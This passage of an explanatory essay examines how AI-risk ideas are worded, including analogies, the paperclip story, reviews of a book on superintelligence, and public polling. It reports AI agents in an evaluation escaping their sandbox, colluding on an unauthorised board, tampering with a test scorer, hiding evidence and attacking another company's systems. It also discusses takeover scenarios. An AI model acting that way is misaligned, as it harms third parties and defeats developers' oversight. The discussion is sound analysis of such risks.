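In these experiments the researchers tried to change only how hard the words were. This is often possible in medicine, where a doctor can write "high blood pressure" instead of "hypertension" without changing the meaning. Many terms in arguments about AI risk have no everyday equivalent, and the usual replacements change the claim.

| Technical term | Everyday replacement | What changes |
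|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Human extinction | Leaves out disasters that people survive but never recover from |
| Existential risk | Worst-case outcomes | Could refer to almost any disaster |
| AI alignment | Keeping AIs under human control | Turns a question about a system's aims into one about people's power to correct it |
| Reward hacking | Cheating | Adds a rule that the system knows and chooses to break |
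| Misaligned | Rogue | Adds a revolt against whoever was in charge |

The Center for AI Safety suggests two replacements for "existential risk" as if they were interchangeable, but one is narrower than the original term and the other is vaguer. Its substitute for "AI alignment" combines alignment with control, which Carlsmith treats as separate problems. The system in his electrical grid example is misaligned but still under human control, so someone who has learned that alignment means control would expect no problem there.

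"Cheating" implies more than "reward hacking". Saying that the boat-racing program cheated when it drove in circles suggests that it knew it should finish the race, but its behaviour shows no sign of that. The word also suggests the wrong remedy, because people catch and punish cheats, whereas the program's developers needed to change what they rewarded. Similarly, lying means saying something one believes to be false, so the claim in *KISS AI Safety* that AI systems lie goes beyond saying that they produce false statements. It may be true of some systems in some situations, but it needs separate evidence.

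Replacing "misaligned" with "rogue" changes who seems to be at fault. Calling a system misaligned naturally raises the question of how its developers trained it. A rogue elephant or a rogue trader has broken away from a group that was behaving properly, so when a company's AI system "goes rogue", the company can look like the first victim.

### One attack and several descriptions

An incident in July 2026 shows how much these words matter. OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out digital tasks by themselves, on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents broke out of the isolated test environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that developers use to share open-source AI.

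METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of its three authors, summarised the findings the next day in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents had helped each other cheat on the test through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

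The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why they had joined. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Finding solutions to particular tasks was one of the less common reasons. Within hours of starting to work together, the agents had found a general way to get the answers, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would reject answers clearly obtained by cheating.

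SC Media UK's headline *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* is close to the investigators' account, and Greenblatt also writes of agents that "cheat". The word fits these agents much better than it fits the boat. They wrote about the risk of disqualification and worked on making their answers look legitimate, which suggests that they had some representation of a rule and the consequences of breaking it. The headline could still mislead, because people who cheat in an exam usually mean to fool the examiner. These agents mainly targeted a piece of software, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

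The Indian Express headline *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* is further from the investigators' account. "Rogue" is a fair word for agents that went beyond what anyone had allowed, but a reader who sees only the headline might guess that they had turned against OpenAI or wanted their freedom. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents' most common aim was to get OpenAI's own test to accept their answers. That is much closer to reward hacking than to rebellion, and it raises different questions, such as why OpenAI's training produced systems that would go to such lengths for a score and why the test was open to tampering. The article does describe the limits that OpenAI placed on the investigation, so its readers learn that the company's conduct is at issue.

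Another weakness of "cheat" is that it fits more than one version of events. In July, Doan and Anderson's Bloomberg article *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* reported that the models had hacked Hugging Face "in search of test answers". By late August, the investigators had concluded that most of the interest was in the scorer. Both explanations involve cheating, so someone who remembered only that word would not notice the change. The body of the article puts "cheat" in quotation marks, but the headline does not. The article also cites the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, for the view that the greatest risk of such systems may be their goal-driven behaviour rather than malicious intent.

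Some of the most striking words came from the agents themselves. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that individual agents were, in their own terms, "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm". Greenblatt explains that some agents deliberately ended their attempt at the test so that the others could learn about the scorer. That was a real loss if the agent's aim was to pass, and the coordination is remarkable. But the agent gave up a test result, while most people take "sacrifice" to mean giving up a life. A METR employee who had not worked on the report went further, writing that OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs living in its infrastructure".

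The investigators' account of the agents' motive is uncertain. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to search more data than people could have read in the time available. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three investigators, said that the agents' own reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he called "very credulous". The investigators also acknowledge in their report that the model might have lied without their noticing. And an agent's written reasons may not be the true causes of what it did. So although "to trick the test's scorer" is short and needs no jargon, a careful headline writer would have had trouble stating the motive even with unlimited space.

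### Whether words for minds are justified

"Cheat", "lie", "sacrifice" and "motive" are words for what people do or have in mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review the objections to using them for AI. (Large language models are the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) One objection is that using such words assumes an answer to the question researchers are studying. Someone who writes that a model "understood" the rule has already credited it with understanding, and experts do this as readily as anyone else.

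In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the grammar of "says" gives ChatGPT the role of a speaker who means something. Avoiding words such as "cheat" would therefore not be enough, because very ordinary verbs have a similar effect.

People also see minds where there are none. In one experiment, participants watched an animation of moving triangles and circles and described it as a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Users credited the first chatbot, ELIZA, with empathy, even though it produced its replies with superficial tricks. Freire and colleagues propose calling this tendency "linguistic pareidolia" when it involves fluent text, after pareidolia, which is seeing faces in clouds. An agent that writes about obeying "the collective" is likely to trigger this tendency in almost any reader, including a journalist or an investigator.

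The main reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work Freire and colleagues also discuss. Dennett argued that the best way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. On this view, saying that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen is justified if it helps the speaker predict the next move, and the speaker doesn't have to believe that the program feels anything.

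Jingxuan He, one of the ExploitGym researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told Doan and Anderson that the team had assumed models would look for shortcuts and had built in a way to detect this. They did not need a theory of machine minds to expect cheating, and they were right. But He said they had not seen a model go into another company's systems to cheat before.

For each case, writers can choose between words by checking whether each would lead readers to expect what the program does. A program that cheats as people do should try to hide what it is doing and behave better when watched. The boat program circled in full view, so "cheat" would lead an observer to expect the wrong things. The agents in July did try to hide evidence, so the word was useful there, but it would also have led people to expect more deception of humans than the investigators found. "Rogue" is less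 useful, because anyone who expected the agents to resist OpenAI for the sake of independence would have looked for the wrong behaviour.

This defence works less well for a general audience. Researchers can use "the model wants a high score" as shorthand for a pattern of behaviour because they know what it leaves out, but a newspaper reader has no reason to treat it as shorthand. METR seems aware of the problem. In July it called for investigations into the "motives" behind incidents of this kind, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* kept the quotation marks. An attentive reader can tell from them that the word isn't meant literally, but not what it means instead. The marks are also easily lost, as the Bloomberg headline shows.

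Words that don't imply a mind also carry assumptions about AI. In Field's survey, 37% of the experts agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives". Calling an AI a "tool" is as large a claim as calling it "rogue", because it implies that the AI does nothing until someone uses it. The word fits poorly when seven hundred agents join an attack nobody ordered. Freire and colleagues suggest "agentic tool" for a system that pursues the goals people specify with some independence, without human-like intentions or moral responsibility. That term is more accurate than "tool" or "rogue", but few people outside the field would know what it meant.

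### Short words for an unfamiliar idea

Readers may not understand an idea even when a writer finds simple words with the right meaning. *The Best Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* makes this complaint about several public explanations of AI risk ("Yud" is Eliezer Yudkowsky). The author believes that writers often shorten their sentences without asking which ideas the reader already has. As the author admits, these are personal impressions from conversations with people outside the field, not from tests.

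The main example is an argument about "black boxes", meaning systems whose inner workings nobody understands. Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote a short summary of it, apparently for a general audience, and it did worse than average when tested on readers. The author expected most people to react to its second step with "I understand all those words individually, but not together". Readers who didn't already have the concept would be unlikely to learn it from the summary, though those who did would recognise it.

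The author's own version has four steps. People have mostly developed technology by understanding how it works. AI developers instead use machine learning, in which a computer learns to produce the outputs they want without anyone telling it how, so people often have no idea why an AI system behaves as it does. The system could therefore easily behave in unpredictable and unwanted ways, and if it is powerful, the consequences could be catastrophic. The author had called the original second step a "huge dump of conceptual information all at once". In the new version, the author uses three sentences to name machine learning, explain what it is, and then describe what people don't understand about the result.

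For comparison, the author also printed a version by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. It describes machine learning as "repeatedly tweaking random systems until they do what we want", which is easier to picture. Both versions explain the concept in plain English, but the author's makes a noticeably stronger claim. In it, people "often have no idea" why an AI system does what it does, while in Claude's, the system's makers "don't fully understand" it. The author's version ends in possible catastrophe, and Claude's in problems that could be "really big and harmful". The author compares the two only on how well they explain, preferring the first and third steps of Claude's version and the second and fourth of the human one.

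Another example is a poster that a friend of the author made for the campaign group PauseAI. It said that a narrow AI learns chess by playing chess, while an artificial general intelligence (AGI) invents a chess AI and uses it as a tool. The only difficult term is "AGI" itself, but the author's partner concluded from the poster that an AGI is an AI that makes a chess AI. The poster gave a vivid detail about what an AGI might do but left out the main point, which is that it can do many different tasks. To catch such mistakes, the author suggests considering what listeners would have to say, if asked to explain the idea back, to show that they had understood it.

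## Explaining by analogy and story

When readers lack a concept, a writer can also explain it by analogy, mapping the parts of a familiar case onto the unfamiliar one. For example, "The heart is a pump" maps a pump's valves onto the heart's valves. Some features of a pump carry over, such as moving liquid in one direction, and others don't, such as having a manufacturer.

An analogy can also be an argument. A pump with a leaking valve moves less liquid, so a heart with a leaking valve should move less blood. This inference is good because the pump's output depends on valves that keep the flow one-way, and the heart has such valves too. "Pumps need oil, so hearts need oil" is a bad inference because pumps need oil for their metal bearings, which hearts don't have. Testing an analogy therefore means working out what produces the result in the familiar case and checking whether the unfamiliar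 case has it too.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Many warnings about AI start from the fact that people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, even though chimpanzees are stronger. The argument is that humans got their power from intelligence, so if they build machines much more intelligent than themselves, the machines will decide what happens to humans. Stuart Russell uses gorillas instead and calls this the gorilla problem. Carlsmith's remark about building a second advanced species relies on the same idea.

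The table applies the comparison to Carlsmith's six premises.

| Premise | What the comparison adds |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems | Almost nothing: evolution produced human intelligence, but that doesn't show that engineers can do better, or when |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | Nothing |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | Nothing: chimpanzees had no part in designing humans |
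| 4. Some systems seek power and do great damage | A little: people destroy chimpanzees' habitat without hating them |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | Its main support: chimpanzees cannot take back control of their future |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | Mixed: chimpanzees are endangered, but they survive, and some people protect them |

Someone convinced by the comparison has therefore heard a reason to believe premise 5 but hardly anything about premises 1 to 3. The most important difference between the two cases is that chimpanzees didn't make humans, whereas AI developers choose what to train, can test it and can decide not to build it. Other differences make the human position worse than the chimpanzees'. For example, software can copy itself in minutes, while humans took many thousands of years to spread around the world.

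Even the support for premise 5 depends on why humans dominate. One person without tools would not dominate a group of chimpanzees. Much of human power comes from language, cooperation in large groups and knowledge built up over generations. If these matter more than individual intelligence, we need to know how well AI systems can cooperate and share what they learn. They may do both very well, but the comparison with chimpanzees is not evidence of this.

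Speakers choose an animal analogy to suit the listener's question. If a listener asks why a machine would hate people, speakers describe road builders who destroy an anthill but have nothing against ants. They use the chimpanzee analogy for listeners who ask how a machine could defeat people. Neither analogy helps answer whether developers can build a machine that cares about people.

### How the paperclip maximizer changed

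The paperclip story, the best-known thought experiment about AI risk, has changed meaning in retelling. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first argued that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have a single arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. Later, he considered how people might fail to give a superintelligence good values. Well-meaning programmers could make "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the machine might then turn the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

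Nobody in either passage asks for paperclips. Bostrom doesn't say what the programmers wanted, or how their mistake led to paperclips.

In the popular version of the paperclip story, someone, often the owner of a paperclip factory, gives an AI an order and it follows the order too literally. The computer scientist Venkat Arun, in *Let's make paperclips!*, calls the example a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI. Someone gives a capable system the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Without hating anyone, it acquires resources, resists being switched off and converts everything within reach into paperclips. The story has also been a computer game since 2017. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes how the player starts by clicking a button to make one paperclip and gradually automates the work until the universe is a paperclip factory. Players learn how a single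 goal creates a need for money and better machines, but the goal itself is just a rule of the game.

LessWrong's reference entry on the paperclip maximizer is now titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. According to a historical note in the entry, many people took the lesson to be that humans gave the AI the wrong goal, which specialists call an outer alignment failure. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant to illustrate inner alignment failure, in which people try to give the AI some other goal but its internal processes settle on one that seems completely arbitrary to humans. The entry therefore replaces the paperclips with tiny molecular squiggles, which nobody would ask an AI to make.

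| Version | Where the goal comes from | What the example suggests people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | An unexplained mistake by programmers | Choose the machine's main goal with great care |
| Popular version | Somebody's order | Word orders better, or build AI that understands what people mean |
| Yudkowsky's stated intention | Training that produces a goal nobody chose | Learn to control which goals training produces |

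An easy reply to the popular version is that today's chatbots can tell that a factory owner doesn't want the Earth turned into paperclips. This is a reasonable answer to a story about a misunderstood order, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's version, in which an AI could understand exactly what people want and pursue something else. Carlsmith's maze example, in which a system may learn to look for green arrows instead of the exit, is much closer to Yudkowsky's version.

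The popular version does have some basis in the original, though, because Bostrom himself ended his paragraph with a warning to be careful what we wish for. The LessWrong entry also includes examples with badly chosen goals, such as an AI that maximises smiles and fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. The entry's edit history, under the old title *Paperclip maximizer*, shows that editors changed the example's stated origin from conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom around 2003 to a post by Yudkowsky on a mailing list. They also replaced a plain statement of the intended lesson with a report of what Yudkowsky has since said about it, so the evidence for his intention is his own later account.

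All three versions include instrumental convergence, so someone who knows only the popular version has still learned an important part of the technical argument.

### The parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded. The first part of the book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, the second tells a story of how it might happen, and the third explains why they think current safety plans will fail and calls for a worldwide halt. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the full thesis, which includes two conditions that the book's title omits, that the superintelligence is built "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present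 understanding of AI.

Every chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book opens with a parable, according to Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, and the argument also relies heavily on comparisons. In chapter 5, they argue that an AI with alien purposes would not create a future full of happy people, any more than humans make sure that their houses contain a prime number of stones. The comparison makes it easy to see that something can matter enormously to one kind of mind and not at all to another, which will then provide it only by accident. But AI companies try to make their systems care about people, whereas nobody has tried to make humans care about prime numbers of stones. The companies also train their systems on human writing, which encodes human values, as Clara Collier points out in *More Was Possible*, her critical review for *Asterisk*. The comparison is therefore fair only if those efforts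 fail.

In chapter 4, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses evolution to begin its case that AI developers will fail to give AI the goals they intend. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sweet food and sex. Humans then invented contraception and sucralose, a sweetener with almost no nutritional value. Similarly, an AI trained to produce one result might end up wanting something else, and the difference would show once it had new options. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, objected in a short online review that AI developers have tools that evolution lacked. They can test a system in a wide range of situations, shape it in detail, partly inspect its internal workings and train it not to want power.

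Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered him in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He agreed about the tools but said that the analogy has a narrower purpose, which is to show that the link between what training rewards and what the trained mind finally wants is complicated. He then gave the argument without evolution:

1. Selecting for success tends to produce minds with many internal forces that happen to balance at success in training.
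2. Today's AI systems show many signs of such forces.
3. Companies' repairs tend to hide the symptoms without reaching the causes. Researchers may carefully restrict what a model does, for instance, only for the restrictions to break when users switch to Portuguese.

This version is harder to remember than the one about sweeteners, but easier to check. Its last step is a claim about the current state of engineering, which could be false now or become false later. MacAskill's list of tools is directly relevant to that claim. Readers who know only the evolutionary story might debate at length whether an AI company resembles natural selection without noticing how much the argument depends on how good the repairs are.

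Other critics objected to the use of parables at all. The AI writer John Pressman said that a real and urgent threat "does not begin with Once Upon a Time". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reported this in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that Pressman didn't appreciate how hard it is to reach people who know nothing about the subject. Neither offered a test of how the parables affect readers. Reviewers' own reactions to the book varied widely. Transformer's *Book Review* called it "a chore to read", though the reviewer had wanted it to be a wake-up call, and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticized it as "a daisy chain of thought experiments". The journalist Timothy Lee, who doubts the central arguments, thought the book surprisingly well written. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* said the book mostly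 provided the simple, clear version of Yudkowsky's case that the reviewer had been missing.

### What the book left to its website

Yudkowsky and Soares moved much of their material to a website, where MIRI describes it as answers to common questions, with background and details "that weren't essential to the book". The site covers topics such as whether one superhuman AI would appear or several, whether there would be early warnings, and what AI companies plan to do about alignment. Critics disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much of this material is inessential.

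Collier's main complaint concerns fast takeoff, the idea that AI will progress rapidly from below human ability to far above it at most intellectual tasks. The book's introduction covers this idea in two sentences. She argues that if progress is gradual, people can learn from their failures with weaker systems, so Yudkowsky and Soares need a fast takeoff to justify their level of certainty about disaster. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier doesn't accept this.

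Max Harms, also of MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He argued that however slowly AI improves, an AI will eventually be able to take over the world, and a failure with that system cannot be undone. He compared this to an asteroid that people have only one chance to deflect, even though they have learned a lot from earlier spacecraft. Bensinger used the example of a ruler who thinks his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. Tests of the general's loyalty while he is weak won't reliably show what he will do when he is strong.

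These analogies show that slow progress alone would not remove the danger, but they leave out how much people could learn in the meantime. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its orbit. That was a useful rehearsal because a dangerous asteroid obeys the same physics. It is much less clear whether the first dangerous AI will resemble its weaker predecessors, and Harms himself calls this a hard question.

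Collier replied in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she thinks the book doesn't adequately address a pretty strong argument that people might be fine because progress will be gradual. Even if she agreed with all the book's conclusions, she wrote, she would not think it made a strong case for them. This seems right as a criticism of the printed argument, since a fuller answer on a website does little for someone who has only the book. Leaving out fast takeoff was a sensible simplification if the argument doesn't need it, because the idea is controversial even among people who worry about AI. But the book claims in its title that everyone dies, not just that everyone might, so it had to show why gradual learning would almost certainly fail.

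MacAskill was "disappointed" for a related reason. He told Bensinger that he had expected some simplification, but that this was the authors' chance to make their strongest case, and what he read was worse than he had expected. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 1–10% and wants society to try many partial remedies at once. Even if present safety work is insufficient, he saw no reason to think that only a worldwide halt would make a difference.

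MacAskill's own review shows that a short text can easily mislead even specialists. Bensinger read it as more or less telling governments to sit back while companies race to build superintelligence. MacAskill replied that he did not believe this, that having the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable, and that he had worded a sentence about regulation poorly.

A reviewer can also admire the explanation without accepting the conclusion. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris called the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. The book did not persuade him of its thesis, because it leaves out counterarguments he considers crucial, but he would still happily recommend it to lay readers. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review for The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper treats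 whether the central claim is correct as the only question that matters.

Part of the disagreement is about how to address the public. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, describes two camps. People who favour gradual measures think moderation keeps academics, companies and officials willing to listen, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to an unequivocal one. Alexander notes that each camp honestly believes its position and also happens to think it makes for better public relations.

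### The takeover story and the conjunction effect

Chapters 7 to 9 tell the story of Sable, an AI trained by the fictional company Galvanic. Sable becomes much more capable during a 16-hour run on a large collection of maths problems that Galvanic sets it. It has developed preferences that nobody intended. It spreads, and a pandemic in several waves helps it take over. MIRI's *Resources for Part II* says that the scenario "isn't a prediction" and that it was written because stories "can be compelling in ways that dry reason cannot". It also cautions readers against becoming fixed on one narrative.

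Psychologists have found a reason for caution. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic studies of the conjunction effect, in which adding detail makes an event seem likelier although it can only make it less likely. Participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. They then judged whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second description. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two events A and B,

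P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and since the last factor is at most 1, the product can never be larger than P(A).

Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect among 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. An invasion gives the suspension a cause, which makes it easier to imagine. (Later experimenters found fewer errors when they asked how many out of 100 people like Linda would fit each description.)

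The Sable story could work on readers in the same way, by giving extinction a vivid cause. If so, some readers would come to think this particular sequence likelier than extinction by AI had seemed before they read it. It is a mistake to rate the detailed sequence above extinction in general, which includes it, but raising one's estimate of extinction after reading a story can be reasonable. A forecaster who had never considered an invasion of Poland could sensibly decide, on hearing of the possibility, that a suspension was likelier than it had seemed.

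Critics can make the opposite mistake. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a review by the psychologist and AI sceptic Gary Marcus, who objected that Yudkowsky and Soares "multiply out improbabilities". As he describes their story, the AI decides to build biological weapons, it blackmails everyone in its way, everyone gives in and the authorities notice nothing. He is right that the story as a whole is improbable. If it had ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all ten happening would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

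But takeover might not require those exact steps. Mowshowitz replied that the AI in the book plans for failures and keeps alternatives ready, so one failed step doesn't save humanity. MIRI's *Why did you pick this setup?* likewise says that Sable has many options and that the story follows an arbitrary one. If twenty such stories were mutually exclusive and each had a 2% chance of coming true, there would be a 40% chance that one of them did.

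A sceptic doubts that there are many routes and questions how likely each one is, and telling one route in detail cannot settle either point. The authors agree that the arguments in Part I, and not the details of the story, "ultimately carry the case". They also invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things turn out well. Writing one is a good way to uncover hidden assumptions, but that story too can be very unlikely even when a good outcome is not. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, adds dates, which make a sequence of events less likely still.

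People usually defend such stories as showing what is possible, not what is likely. Many people cannot imagine how a computer program could harm anyone outside a computer, and one workable route is enough to answer them. Gwern Branwen offered an earlier takeover story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), as something that "may help stretch your imagination". The defence is sound if each step could really happen. A writer can make blackmail succeed in a story whether or not it would in reality, so a sceptic can fairly ask for evidence that a necessary step is feasible.

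Even a feasible story can show only that extinction is possible, which is much less than the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* claims. On its page for the book, Penguin promises "one possible extinction scenario" and then repeats the title's claim that everyone dies. Supporting that claim takes the whole argument of Part I.

The story has since been simplified for a 40-minute video. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes and the reasons for them. The video simplifies or cuts several plot points to save time, and the list gives the maths problems and the waves of the pandemic as examples of the original's complexity. Cutting a detail can only make a story more likely, even if viewers find the result less convincing. The video also changes some of Sable's abilities to match current AI more closely, because in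 the book Sable can do things that today's systems can't, such as reason in raw numbers instead of words. This makes the story depend less on a forecast about technology and more on what present systems would do if they had the chance.

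## Letting one outcome stand for many

The Sable story has one outcome, extinction. People who warn about AI without telling a story usually choose one outcome too, because a message about everything AI might do is hard to follow. Social scientists call this framing, which means selecting some aspects of an issue and so shaping how an audience interprets the whole. People who hear about AI mainly as a cause of extinction may think it calls for treaties, as nuclear weapons do, while people who hear mainly about biased software may think of civil rights law.

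Researchers have tested three choices of outcome on Americans: extinction, jobs and children, and bias. Each did well on at least one measure, but the measures were very different.

### Extinction

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war.

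The Center said in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might help. It also wanted everyone to know how many experts were worried. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, the Center said it hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. According to holo.mg's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that brevity would unite experts who might disagree on specifics.

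These reasons mostly concern getting signatures, not helping the public understand the danger. A short sentence attracts more signatories because it leaves out whatever they disagree about. Here that was nearly the whole technical argument: how AI might kill everyone, how likely that is, when it could happen and what governments should do. A scientist who puts the chance at 0.1% and one who puts it at 50% could both sign, if each thinks that is high enough to make it a priority. The sentence is good evidence that many experts take the risk of extinction seriously, but it doesn't explain why.

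The Center for AI Safety supplied some of what the statement left out in other places. The preamble, which was more than twice as long as the statement according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), mentions "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (2023) reported that Hendrycks also sent a news outlet a list of "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, including biological weapons. But the headline of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim that the two dangers are equally large. The signatories had agreed only that both should be priorities.

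*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed in a poll that the think tank Rethink Priorities ran on 2 and 3 June 2023, within days of the statement's release. Rethink Priorities then put the question to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their reasons into themes, allowing each answer to fit more than one.

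| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments using AI on their own people are a bigger danger |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
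| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "AI technology should be embraced" |
| AI is not capable of harm | 5% | A computer cannot be conscious |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Worried people watch too many films |

Many of the people in the top row objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which takes up much of the sentence. Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons may provoke a backlash, though someone who rejects the comparison might still support action on AI. Others said climate change was more urgent. Among people who disagreed, younger people were more likely than older people to mention other priorities (43.3% against 27.8%).

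The researchers also noted that many people considered AI's current inability to cause extinction reason enough not to prioritize it now. Someone who worries about AI would reply that preparations take time, or that AI may improve quickly, but the sentence includes neither point.

Rethink Priorities made its own mistake when it summarized these findings on its website. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* gives 7.9% as the share who thought AI was not yet a threat. In the full report that share is 21.6%, and 7.9% is the share who gave this reason and also said other priorities mattered more. The summary therefore makes the objection look just over a third as common as it was.

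People can agree with a statement without being very concerned about it. In other work, Rethink Priorities concluded from polling that AI risk worries the public substantially less than nuclear weapons or climate change. The poll also didn't test whether the 59% who agreed understood how AI could cause extinction. Respondents' explanations give some evidence of what they believe about AI, but the researchers analysed only those from people who disagreed, and noted that many who agreed just repeated that AI was risky.

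*US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) describes Rethink Priorities as independent and non-partisan, but the organization is not indifferent to the subject. Its report on disagreement gives advice on communicating AI risk and suggests that spreading answers to common objections might increase public support for AI safety.

### Jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should stop leading with extinction. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their paper is openly about how to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They accept that AI could cause extinction but think most people cannot engage with the idea, for three reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid AI progress seem unrealistic.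 They also pay more attention to what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody can relate a machine takeover to theirs.

Nuclear war is a counterexample, since it is also deadly and, for most people, remote, yet the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected public opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and that millions of people remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. If they are right, a serious incident involving AI could make warnings about catastrophe more effective.

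A survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest.

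This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose, so they can't rate everything as very important. The scores are therefore relative, and even if all 18 messages were persuasive, some would still come last. With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can strongly affect the theme's score. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what’s even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as most and least compelling about equally often.

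According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the results section, however, the theme came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, which is still a poor result.

People may also find a message compelling without acting on it. The survey was supposed to identify messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody counted signatures or letters. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. So jobs, the theme that did best in the survey, may be a weak one for mobilising people.

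The survey measured reactions, not understanding, and accuracy is partly irrelevant to the paper's purpose. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so reports of a teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot may make such deaths seem more common than they are. They still recommend vivid stories of real harms, "regardless of how common they may be".

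A larger difficulty is that the plan relies on everyday worries about jobs and children to create what the paper calls "policy demand" for measures that reduce AI risks, including catastrophic ones. A government could satisfy worried parents with an age limit on chatbots and worried workers with money for retraining, and neither measure would make it easier to correct or stop a powerful AI system. Some policies, such as requiring companies to let outsiders test their systems, would help with both everyday and catastrophic risks. But a campaign that never mentions loss of control gives its supporters no reason to insist on those policies over the others.

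### Bias

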